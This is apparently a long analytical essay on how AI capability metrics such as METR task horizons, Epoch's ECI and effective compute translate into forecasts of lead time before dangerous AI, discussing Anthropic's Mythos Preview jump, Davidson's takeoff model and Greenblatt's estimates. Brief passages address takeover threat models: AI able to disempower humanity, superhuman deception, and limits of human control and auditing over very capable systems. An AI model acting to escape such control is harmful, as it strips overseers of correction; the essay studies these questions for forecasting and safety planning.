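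Task horizons have also grown unevenly. On METR's corrected figures, the horizon rose tenfold in 21 months, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 minutes for o1. It then rose eighteenfold in under 14 months, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

A forecast that starts from a single model also depends on whether that model happened to score above or below the trend. Epoch's 90% range for the score of the next record-setting model is about 9 points wide, which is seven or eight months of progress at the current rate. Starting from the trend line instead of the latest record avoids most of this problem if the trend hasn't changed.

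### One gap in several units

Going from a task horizon of 16 hours to a danger threshold of one working month (167 hours) takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, or 10 to 22 months on METR's trends.

Measuring the same gap on another metric requires a conversion rate. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it observed that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon, so the gap is about 17 points. For compute, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.454%. A model would therefore need (167/16)^(1/0.454), or about 175 times, the effective compute to cross the same gap.

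| Metric | Size of the gap | Rate | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | 3.4 doublings | 89 days each | 10 months |
| ECI | 17 points | 14 points a year | 14 to 15 months |
| Task horizon | 3.4 doublings | 196 days each | 22 months |
| Effective compute | 175× | 15× a year | 23 months |
| Training compute, with no better recipes | 175× | 5× a year | 39 months |

The last row comes from counting FLOP and assuming that training recipes stop improving, which few people expect. The other four rows are all defensible, and the longest time among them is 2.3 times the shortest.

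The effective-compute row agrees well with the slower of the two horizon rows. Growth of 15 times a year and an exponent of 0.454 imply that horizons double every 206 days, close to METR's long-run estimates. The ECI row agrees with METR's trend since 2023, in which horizons double every 131 days. Both conversions give more than 10 months, so a forecaster who prefers that figure has to rely on the horizon trend since 2024 alone.

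### From ECI points to hours

The number of Epoch points per doubling of METR's time horizon has fallen below 5 for recent models. Pairing Epoch's September scores with METR's corrected horizons gives 5.0 points per doubling from GPT-4 to o1 (16.5 points over 3.3 doublings), 3.4 from o1 to GPT-5, and 2.5 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. At 2.5 points per doubling, the gap to a horizon of one working month is 8.5 points instead of 17, and the lead time is about 7 months.

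That last exchange rate is uncertain, because METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6 is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 6 points per doubling. Estimates from the trend rates also vary. A gain of 14 points a year works out to 3.4 points per doubling if horizons double every 89 days, 5.0 at 131 days and 7.5 at 196 days.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, has the closest published fit. It fits the logarithm of METR's horizon as a straight line in the score on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Anthropic publishes these scores only as a chart, so the consultant read the values off it. For 50% horizons, the line explained more than 99% of the variation.

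The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both series rose steadily over time and any two such series correlate strongly, whatever the connection between them. A harder test would use models away from the frontier, such as small, cheap ones, and check whether models with equal scores also have equal horizons. Even a perfect fit would cover only the range in which METR can measure horizons, and a lead-time estimate depends on the conversion beyond that range.

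### From compute to hours

Whitfill and colleagues have a theory behind their conversion as well as a fit. They begin with the assumption that effective compute determines the horizon, which gives

horizon growth = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the annual change in the logarithm. They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, that the supply of compute limits the experiments, and that ideas may get harder to find. Under these assumptions, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to experimental compute. If a company also divides its compute between experiments and training in fixed shares, the equation reduces to

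horizon growth = constant × growth of total research compute

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. In the example above, a lead time of 22 months would become 44. Whitfill and colleagues also modeled a case where human researchers contribute to algorithms too. With the number of researchers growing as before, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

Their model predicts that, for a fixed training recipe, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a recipe. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for models whose training did not use compute most efficiently.

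Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin. It covers two model families and 30 data points, and shows some sign of levelling off at the top. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores, and they ran METR's tasks on the Llama models less carefully than METR normally does.

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because models would still be short of it when compute growth slows. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

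Newer measurements have made part of this forecast outdated. A model had a 16-hour horizon in March 2026, and on METR's slow trend, horizons would reach one working month 22 months later, in early 2028. That is about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so most of the predicted delay for this milestone would disappear, though longer horizons would still be delayed.

More basically, the derivation relies on horizons and research compute both having grown at constant rates between 2019 and 2025, and horizons have since grown faster. If their doubling time fell from 196 days to 89, the model implies that the exponential growth rate of compute more than doubled, for example from 5-fold a year to about 35-fold. Estimates of training compute show no such increase, though nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for experiments. Reinforcement learning could also explain the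 faster growth in horizons, by raising the horizon gained from each unit of compute.

The model also assumes that no software-only singularity occurs, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model is accurate only until such a process starts. This is a serious limitation for estimating lead time, because forecasters who expect a software-only singularity will expect the shortest lead times and can't use this model to estimate them.

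A more direct method would be to compare compute and horizon across many frontier models. Public data doesn't allow this, since only seven systems in Costa's audit have both figures. All 35 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a METR horizon, but 19 lack a compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

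Costa draws a line through the seven systems but warns against reading it as a law. Compute, data and thinking time all grew, and algorithms improved, over the years when these models came out, so the line can't show which of these changes lengthened the horizon. The missing systems are also not a random subset, because they include the newest closed models. Forecasters most need the exchange rate for those models, but have to take it from older ones.

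The record also depends heavily on METR, whose Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of Costa's 71 substantive measurements. He calculates that this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour some kind of model, the error will affect every conversion that uses them, and there is no second long series of horizons to check them against. Costa used only public data, so the companies may be able to make much better conversions for their own models.

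### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used these conversions in a new test of whether the company's progress had sped up. The company computed its version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then kept only the Anthropic models that had set a company record, fitted one straight line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

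With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. The higher ratio is based on a single new model and a period of two months. If that model had been announced a month later with the same gain, the ratio would have been about 2.9.

Anthropic was cautious about the size of the bend. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely, so its score had large error bars, and another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the jump bigger or smaller. The company had also set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it corrected later that month. That mistake doesn't affect the ratio of slopes, because it changed only the scale's zero point and unit.

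One analyst took the top of the range, a speedup of 4.28, and concluded that Anthropic had made 8.6 months of progress in two months. Horizons had been doubling about every three months, so the speedup meant a doubling every 0.7 months, or 2.86 doublings in two months. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, so Mythos Preview's would be 87 hours. The analyst thought the jump was probably an outlier. Reading the chart by eye gives a smaller jump of 7 or 8 points over Opus 4.6, which is five or six months of progress at the old rate. At 5 points per doubling, Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 34 hours.

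The fit in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* gave a time horizon of 40.3 hours. METR then measured at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every 89 days, reaching a one-month horizon takes under 3 months from a starting horizon of 87 hours, 6 months from 40 hours and 10 months from 16 hours.

METR's result is only weak evidence against the 87-hour figure, because its task suite could not have confirmed a horizon that long even if the figure was right. The consultant's prediction of 5.5 hours for the 80% horizon is easier to check because it is well within the range of the tasks.

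What the jump meant for lead time also depended on its cause. If AI systems had started to speed up Anthropic's research, each new model could speed up the next, and the faster pace would probably last. Anthropic argued against this on four grounds:

- The people behind the advances it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without much help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to back up in public, because the details are sensitive.
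- The bend came before Mythos Preview was in use, so any help from AI would have come from earlier and weaker models.
- Technical staff put their productivity gain from the new model at around fourfold, but research also needs compute. The company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and that reaching two would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.
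- Several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own shrank when the company looked into them.

The third argument relies on an estimate of how much progress depends on researchers and how much on compute, which nobody outside the company can check. The second argument is the strongest, but it also means that the test could not have detected a speedup caused by Mythos Preview itself.

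Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. It scored about 1 point above a line rising 13.6 points a year, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a newsletter post on the release, attributes the difference to Mythos Preview's larger size and suggests that Anthropic probably evaluated it after a longer delay than its other models. This seems plausible, but Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about the frontier because it was less capable than Mythos Preview. Its score shows that Opus models were still improving at the old rate, but not that the frontier had slowed again.

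Sceptics also pointed to Epoch AI's public index. Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public scale with help from Claude Opus and found a smaller jump, although at least one score in his conversion doesn't match the published one. Epoch's September data include no score for Mythos Preview, and the record of the highest scores across all companies shows no change in trend in the spring of 2026. Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the trend line.

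The public scores do show a faster pace for Anthropic alone. They rose from 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June, a rate of 22 points a year. Some of this rise was catching up, since Opus 4.6 was 2 points below the all-company trend when it came out.

A one-off jump brings every later threshold closer by the same number of months, while a lasting increase in slope shortens the time to each by the same proportion. At 13.6 points a year, a one-off jump to 5.8 points above the line takes about five months off the time to any later threshold. The effect of a change in slope depends on the new rate. A threshold 28 points above Mythos Preview is about two years away at 13.6 points a year, one year at 28.8 and five months at 67.4.

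Results from July favour the one-off jump. On the corrected chart, Mythos Preview scored about 159. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 three and a half months later. By then, the frontier should have reached about 179 at the fastest of those rates, 167.5 at the middle one and 163 at the old one. Anthropic scored Opus 5 at 162.1, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic refits its index for each system card and the 159 was read off a chart. Opus 5 was still above the old trend line, and no earlier Opus model had been clearly above it. Anthropic does not interpret this as a further change of slope, but it considers the evidence inconclusive.

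## Is any of these scales linear in capability?

Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's old trend line. The size of that advance depends on whether a point near 160 represents as much added ability as a point near 130. A metric is linear in capability if each additional unit represents the same increase in ability anywhere on the scale. Such a metric would be an interval scale for capability, not only for test results.

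In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing metric meets this standard. He says the score has to be linear in the trait that the test measures, and that trait has to be linear in the ability that people care about. A test can rank people correctly even if these relationships are loose, since the person with the higher mark in a maths test is probably better at maths. But the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful only if both relationships are very close to linear. Sprinting meets this condition, since someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed also helps footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

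### Epoch's case for the ECI

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear because ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The idea comes from an assumption by Ho and colleagues that a model's score on a test rises roughly linearly with its capability, except where the test is too easy or too hard to show a difference. The S-shaped link function is a smooth version of this assumption. Ho and colleagues support it by pointing out that benchmark scores generally follow S-curves as training compute grows or time passes.

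The capability scores also predict task horizons, which Ho and colleagues did not use to calculate them. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had METR horizons and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in log horizons, while the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. With the horizon in minutes, the line is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

One unit of C, or roughly 24 ECI points, therefore multiplies the horizon by 40. This means ECI points and hours cannot both be equal steps in ability. Epoch accepts this, and gives task horizons as its example of something people care about that may not be linear in ECI.

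People can check whether two steps are "equally impressive" against their own impressions. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Both explanations are reasonable, but if impressions can't count as evidence against the scale, it is unclear what "equally impressive" means.

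### Where the intervals come from

Lewis's main objection is that benchmark data determine only the order of the models, while the distances between them depend on the link function, the assumed relationship between capability and score. On the S-curve, the capability gap between scores of 27% and 88% is about equal to the gap between 95% and 99.7%. With a straight-line link, the first gap would be 13 times the second. According to Lewis, the two links fit Ho and colleagues' data almost equally well, with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explaining 86.8% of the variation and the S-curve explaining 86.4%.

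Statisticians used game results to settle a similar question in chess. They replaced the normal curve in Elo's original system with a logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy for a comparable test.

Lewis considers the choice between these two curves a minor problem, because overlapping tests keep the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank changes little, as the two correlate at about 0.97. A more serious problem is that the exponential of the ECI would fit equally well. If γ = e^C for each model and δ = e^D for each test, the ECI equation becomes

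score = γ^α / (γ^α + δ^α)

The quantity γ is the benchmark version of Bradley-Terry strength, and it relates to C much as a chess player's strength relates to their Elo rating. When a model's C rises steadily, its γ rises exponentially. Both scales predict exactly the same scores, so no benchmark result could show which one is the real ability.

The ECI also assumes that the tests' curves differ only in difficulty and slope. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general ability in the same way. If each test can have its own rising curve, the data again determine only the order.

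Better models arrive together with harder tests, because benchmark designers want to separate the current models and so aim new tests at roughly their level. Suppose the rate of progress halves, but each new test also covers half the range of ability that the old ones did. Models would still climb from 20% to 80% on each test in the same number of months. The ECI can detect the slowdown only by estimating that the new tests have steeper slopes, and that estimate relies on the shared curve.

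School testing has a similar difficulty. When researchers combine tests for different ages into one scale, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down with age, depending on the method. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, with many scores missing.

One fix would be to use only tests with equal slopes. A given gain in ability would then multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test, which would make the log-odds a true interval scale. But the scale would measure the ability to answer test questions, and how that relates to ability at mathematics or research would be as uncertain as before.

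### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The horizon in hours has a true zero and a plain meaning, but Lewis's comparison of two consecutive Anthropic models suggests that it isn't linear in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between them would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

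On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds was 13 doublings below Opus 4.5's, so the step adds about a tenth to the progress since GPT-2.

Measurement error could explain this comparison. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and the bottom of its confidence interval is 5.3 hours, only 25 minutes more than the estimate for Opus 4.5. At 80% success, the step was 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on one model, because Opus 4.5 also gained more minutes over Opus 4.1 than Opus 4.1 had in total, at both success rates. Any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the last seven months than in its whole previous history.

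Someone who thinks ability is proportional to hours can reply that intuitions are a poor guide to exponential growth. Lewis takes this reply seriously, since human eyes and ears also respond roughly to the logarithm of the intensity of light and sound. He answers that, on this view, many orders of magnitude of mathematical ability would separate a child learning times tables from a doctoral student. An AI could then be 100 times better than the average expert and still be far from superhuman.

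This seems a good reason to reject hours as a measure of ability, but it doesn't show that the logarithm is right. On a square-root scale, the step to Opus 4.6 adds 57% to all earlier progress, and nobody's intuitions are precise enough to choose between that and the logarithm's 10%.

A separate argument for the logarithm comes from how long people take over hard tasks. Lewis suggests that human time grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability. Studies of response times support this, because they tend to find that times are spread symmetrically around the average on a logarithmic scale and that a given difference in ability changes them by a constant factor. If the same is true of METR's tasks, an AI whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon, because the human times METR measured grow exponentially with difficulty.

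### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A change in slope means a change in the pace of progress only if each unit of the metric still represents the same amount of capability. The ECI's growth rate rose by about 90% in April 2024, and that of METR's time horizons rose by about 40% in October. These increases could be read as confirming each other. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* acknowledges that horizons could be growing faster because of METR's choice of coding tasks, and uses the ECI as a check.

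The statistical evidence for a bend in the ECI is fairly strong, though it comes from only 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI redrew the sample 2,000 times, a line with a bend beat a straight one in 90% of cases by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one. The 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well.

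For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record for each of four metrics and checked how well they predicted the rest. Three of the metrics showed a speedup: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best description was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

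Progress on the fourth metric, an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML V2, did not speed up. Similarly, *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that a single curve fitted time horizons on WeirdML from June 2023 to February 2026.

The other reading is that a change in the tests caused both accelerations. Lewis notes that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models good at these things. He found that slopes were about 1.5 times as steep on the newer benchmarks as on the older ones. The ECI formula is supposed to allow for differences in slope, but it can't correct for a change in what the tests measure, so reasoning models will seem to improve faster if "general capability" comes to mean reasoning.

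METR's suite may also measure progress unevenly, because it combines very short tasks with much longer ones made up of many steps. Longer tasks should separate models more sharply, because small differences in the error rate per step compound. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and Lewis finds that the share of tasks completed does start to rise faster at about that point.

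He also reports that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by about a quarter if one edits the data so that the model passes every short task it failed. METR fits one curve to all the tasks, so perfect results on the short ones make the curve steeper, and it then drops through 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore get a lower horizon by being more reliable on short tasks, which is a defect in the metric regardless of what happened in 2024.

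The straight line for WeirdML fits both readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. On Lewis's reading, WeirdML is a single test, so there are no joins between tests that could create a false speedup. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not targeted WeirdML's conditions, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in slope.

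Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive. The newer tests may really be steeper, in which case the ECI could have corrected for them properly. The older tests may also look shallow only because most models in the data now score near the maximum on them.

Some evidence of faster progress doesn't depend on joining tests together. Ho and Berg used the science questions of GPQA Diamond to estimate that o1's gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, ten months before the first reasoning model, so the introduction of a new test can't explain the jump. Progress probably did speed up on questions like these, whose answers are easy to check, but it's unclear how far the speedup extends. Epoch AI also warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline figures suggest.

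Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI will become dangerous after as much further progress as it made in the two years before April 2024. At Epoch's earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, that is about 17 points. If the speedup was real, models now gain 17 points in 13 months. If ability grew steadily and each point came to represent less of it, the same progress will take two years again.

### Temperature, money and prediction

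The history of temperature measurement offers some hope for a linear capability scale. Early thermometers also had limits, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure. Both liquids expand slightly unevenly as they warm, so their scales disagreed. Scientists reached the modern scale by repeatedly correcting instruments and theory against each other.

Lewis also compares AI metrics to thermometers, but thinks AI measurement has further to go than thermometry did. Thermometer scales were slightly distorted relative to one another, whereas the ECI rises linearly while the time horizon rises exponentially. Thermometer makers could also calibrate against the freezing and boiling points of water. The ECI's two fixed points are AI models whose scores are set by convention.

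One reader replied that even temperature has no single correct scale for every purpose. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, and engineers look for measurements that predict the outcome they need. This reply seems right, but it changes the question from whether a scale is linear in capability to whether it is linear in something specific, such as the cost of an attack.

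Lewis finds money the least bad alternative, because what customers pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar case for economic data, which she considers slower and harder to collect but generally more meaningful. She is more comfortable than Lewis with task horizons, since hours are at least a natural unit.

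Economic value doesn't follow the horizon closely. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's heavily caveated estimates of AI's effect on software engineers went from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup. Revenue is no safer to extrapolate. One reader calculated that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on trend, it would equal the rest of the world economy in about three years. The larger drawback for estimating lead time is that sales lag behind capability, so they may give little early warning. A model could pass a danger threshold before anyone had sold access to it.

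A third reply is that a scale can predict well without being linear in capability. Models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, which is why the ECI can predict horizons. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Lewis's post argued for taking the logarithm of the horizon because the trend then becomes a straight line. Lewis answered that a convenient line doesn't show what ability is proportional to.

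The convenient line may still be enough for a forecaster, because a lead-time estimate depends more on a steady trend than on a scale that is linear in ability. The distortion then affects only the choice of threshold. As Lewis points out, such forecasts rest on the claim that a certain number of FLOP or hours would be transformative, and nobody can check that claim until models reach that number.

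He still thinks the numbers have some meaning. People can often compare large gaps even without a proper scale. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly bigger than the one between Iceland and the United States. He accepts that AI capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power, but he objects to forecasts that need much more precision than that.

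### What each side would accept as evidence

Epoch AI mainly lacks tests that cover a long enough run of models, especially outside programming and mathematics. If the trends on several such tests, kept unchanged, all bent in 2024, that would support a general speedup and leave little for Lewis's explanation to account for. If the trends all stayed straight, Epoch would have to limit its claim to the fields that developers have targeted.

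Lewis did not refit the ECI on older and newer benchmarks separately, because each fit would have less data and might miss a real speedup. He expects the speedup to survive a different link function, and to shrink only a little if each model is scored on tests older than itself. He would not treat either result as proof that the intervals are sound, but he would count it strongly against the ECI if the speedup disappeared. He also suggests simulating tests with slightly different curves. If small differences created a large false acceleration, that would seriously undermine the ECI's intervals. His objection would matter much less in practice if it took distortions far bigger than any in the real data.

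He admits that no single statistical test could settle the broader claim of linearity. That would take a nearly lawlike relationship between the score and something outside the benchmarks, one that holds for weak models as well as strong ones.

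## How do published forecasts and safety policies depend on their metric?

Forecasters and AI companies could not wait for a scale that is linear in capability, so they picked other metrics and based their forecasts and safety policies on them. Several have published enough of their working for others to redo the calculations.

### Davidson's gap in effective compute

Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy covers the gap in effective compute between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson thinks AI at the second point could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. The time between the two points is therefore close to the lead time before dangerous AI, if the 20% point is treated as the warning.

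No experiment measures the distance between these points, so Davidson combined several weak clues. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude of compute. Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. A brain 10% bigger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 120 points if the relationship held that far. A model ten times the size might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude.

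Two other clues conflict about the size of the gap. If the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months, while training on problems that take seconds is enough for a fifth of tasks, the gap exceeds five orders of magnitude. But automating part of a job is hard without reorganising the rest, so an AI that can readily take over a fifth of cognitive work may be nearly able to do all of it. Davidson settled on four orders of magnitude and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

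The full model gets from the simple estimate of eight years to about three in several steps:

- A more careful treatment of how fast people can expand investment lengthens the crossing to about 12 years.
- Letting AI do a growing share of the work on chips and algorithms shortens it to about 5, because progress speeds up along the way.
- Davidson then ran the model many times with different plausible inputs. A very large gap is impossible if human-level AI turns out to be easy to train, and excluding such combinations lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median time to about 4 years.
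- Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy brought the median down to about 3 years. The middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

A forecaster who skips the simulation and assumes constant growth gets these times for the same gap of four orders of magnitude:

| Growth in effective compute | Assumption behind it | Time to cross the gap |
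|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | Training compute grows, recipes stay the same | 5.7 years |
| 15× a year | Recipes also become 3 times as efficient each year | 3.4 years |
| 30× a year | Recipes become 6 times as efficient | 2.7 years |
| 300× a year | Recipes become 60 times as efficient, MIRI's estimate for catch-up | 1.6 years |

The second row is close to Davidson's median, but mostly by coincidence. It uses growth of 15 times a year, which is more than twice as fast as the half an order of magnitude a year in his simple calculation, but it leaves out the acceleration from AI doing research. In his simulations, that acceleration shortens the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. Applying the same factor to 3.4 years would give 1.4 years, although this could count some of AI's help twice if recent growth already includes it.

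Assuming constant growth in effective compute leaves out limits on investment. In Davidson's simple calculation, effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while developers increase the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run. Once they can't increase that share any further, growth falls to 0.4. The full model also accounts for whether there are enough chips to run all the copies of an AI that would replace human workers, which a trend in training compute can't show.

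The size of the gap affects the estimated time more than the growth rate does. At a growth rate of 15 times a year, crossing a gap of one order of magnitude takes 10 months, and crossing a gap of eight takes nearly 7 years. This eightfold range is more than twice as wide as the range in the table, and it is based on clues such as the link between brain size and IQ.

The metric also limits which dangers the forecast can cover. Davidson says the model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, although these abilities may improve along with those it can predict. If a danger threshold depends on deception, forecasters need a separate argument to place it on the effective-compute scale.

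### Two ways of comparing AI with experts

Ryan Greenblatt's analysis starts later than Davidson's, at the point where AI can do almost all of an AI company's research. In his 2025 Redwood Research post, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates that effective compute would then grow about a million-fold in a year if the company went as fast as possible. To work out what this would mean for ability, he converts orders of magnitude of effective compute into differences between people.

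He suggests that one order of magnitude triples the number of copies of the AI, makes each copy 25% faster and increases its ability. In one of his two models of the gain in ability, the AI improves its rank among human professionals 20-fold. In the other, it gains about 1.2 standard deviations on a bell curve of ability within the profession.

The two models give similar results for fairly good professionals but not for the best. In a profession of two million people, someone 4 standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd. A 20-fold gain in rank would make them about third, whereas a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would make them one in ten million, the best in five professions of that size.

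Above the human range, the models diverge much further. Greenblatt assumes that AI starts slightly below the best humans. After a million-fold increase in effective compute, the rank model makes it as good as the best person in a typical research field across about a million Earths. The other model puts it about 6 standard deviations above the best human, or 11 above the median. If ability followed a true bell curve, it would take about 10^21 Earths to find someone that good.

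Greenblatt doesn't take that last number literally, since human variation must have a limit. He still prefers to use standard deviations above the human range, because the best possible Go program would probably beat the best player from a billion earths, and the rank model underestimates how fast such progress would be. He thinks the rank model may be more accurate near the top of the human range.

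The figure of 1.2 is very uncertain. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher on the exams Greenblatt compared. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the previous model by about one standard deviation in programming and mathematics contests, with perhaps ten times the effective compute in reinforcement learning at each step. The relationship between brain size and IQ would imply 2 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, but Greenblatt gives it less weight than the AI results.

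He then considers whether people could control such systems with fairly ordinary methods and without much better trusted AI. He thinks they probably could not control systems 6 standard deviations above the best humans if millions of copies ran at 200 times human speed. At 4 standard deviations, with strict limits on speed and numbers, he thinks heavy human auditing might barely be enough.

If one treats 4 as the warning and 6 as the danger threshold, the distance is 2 standard deviations. The lead time then depends on how much ability an order of magnitude buys and how fast effective compute grows:

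| Gain per order of magnitude | Orders of magnitude needed | At 15× a year | At a million-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations | 1.7 | 17 months | 3 months |
| 6 standard deviations (highest brain-size estimate) | 0.3 | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 20-fold in rank | 6.7 | 5.7 years | 13 months |

The last row changes only the rule for moving between the same two points on the bell curve. Going from 9 to 11 standard deviations above the median means becoming about 600 million times rarer, which takes 6.7 steps of 20-fold each. Greenblatt's Go example is a good reason to think the progress implied by this row is too slow. Even so, his two rules for converting compute into ability, which agree well among fairly good professionals, give lead times that differ by a factor of four outside the human range.

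The faster column applies if AI has already taken over its own research when it reaches the warning level, as Greenblatt assumes. His two cases also differ in the number and speed of AI copies, so strict limits on these might add time that no measure of ability would show.

Greenblatt also gives a method that avoids this conversion. Suppose AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, a gap of about 3 standard deviations. If the next year brings five ordinary years of progress, AI improves by two and a half times that gap, or 7.5 standard deviations. The compute method gives 7.2. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the two-year figure is illustrative and the five-year figure is largely the same guess as the million-fold increase.

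### From one anchor to three

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model simulates the growth of effective compute, so it needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

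The group originally used METR's task horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. A forecaster guessed the horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the model converted that guess into a compute requirement using the past relationship between horizons and effective compute. The group now acknowledges that it is unclear which horizon is right, or whether any finite horizon would be.

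If a forecaster cuts the guessed requirement from three years of human work to one, AI needs 1.6 fewer doublings. At METR's doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, the milestone arrives about 5, 7 or 10 months earlier. The difference is smaller if each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the cut removes the last and quickest doublings. The group says people disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and that this can produce vastly different predictions.

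Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is only hours or days. A requirement of a one-year horizon could therefore already have been met or still be far off, depending on which tasks and success rate the forecaster has in mind.

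A new version of METR's test suite can also move the forecast. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included data on new models and the switch from version 1.0 of the suite to version 1.1, which shows faster growth for many of the same models.

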